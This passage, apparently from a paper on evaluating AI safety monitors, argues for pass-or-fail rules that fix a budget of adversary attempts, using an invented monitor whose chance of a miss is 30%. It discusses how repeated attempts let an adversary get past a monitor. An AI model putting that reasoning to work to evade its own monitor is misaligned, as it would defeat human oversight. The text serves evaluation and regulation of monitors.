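A pass-or-fail rule can include the number of attempts. The hardest objection to answer is that a company deciding whether to deploy a monitor, or a regulator setting a limit, needs one number rather than a curve. But NIST's biometric rules specify both an error rate and a budget of attempts, and they are no harder to apply as a result. A rule for monitors could require at most a 5% chance of any miss in 100 attempts, at a false positive rate of at most 1%, against an adversary who sees only verdicts. The invented monitor would fail, because its chance of a miss is 30%. A developer who prefers a single score could report the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance of any miss below 5%, which for this monitor is six if the adversary gets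 no feedback.

Whoever makes the decision should fix the attempt budget before seeing any results. Robustness curves can cross, so a developer who chooses the budget afterwards can often find one at which its own monitor performs best.
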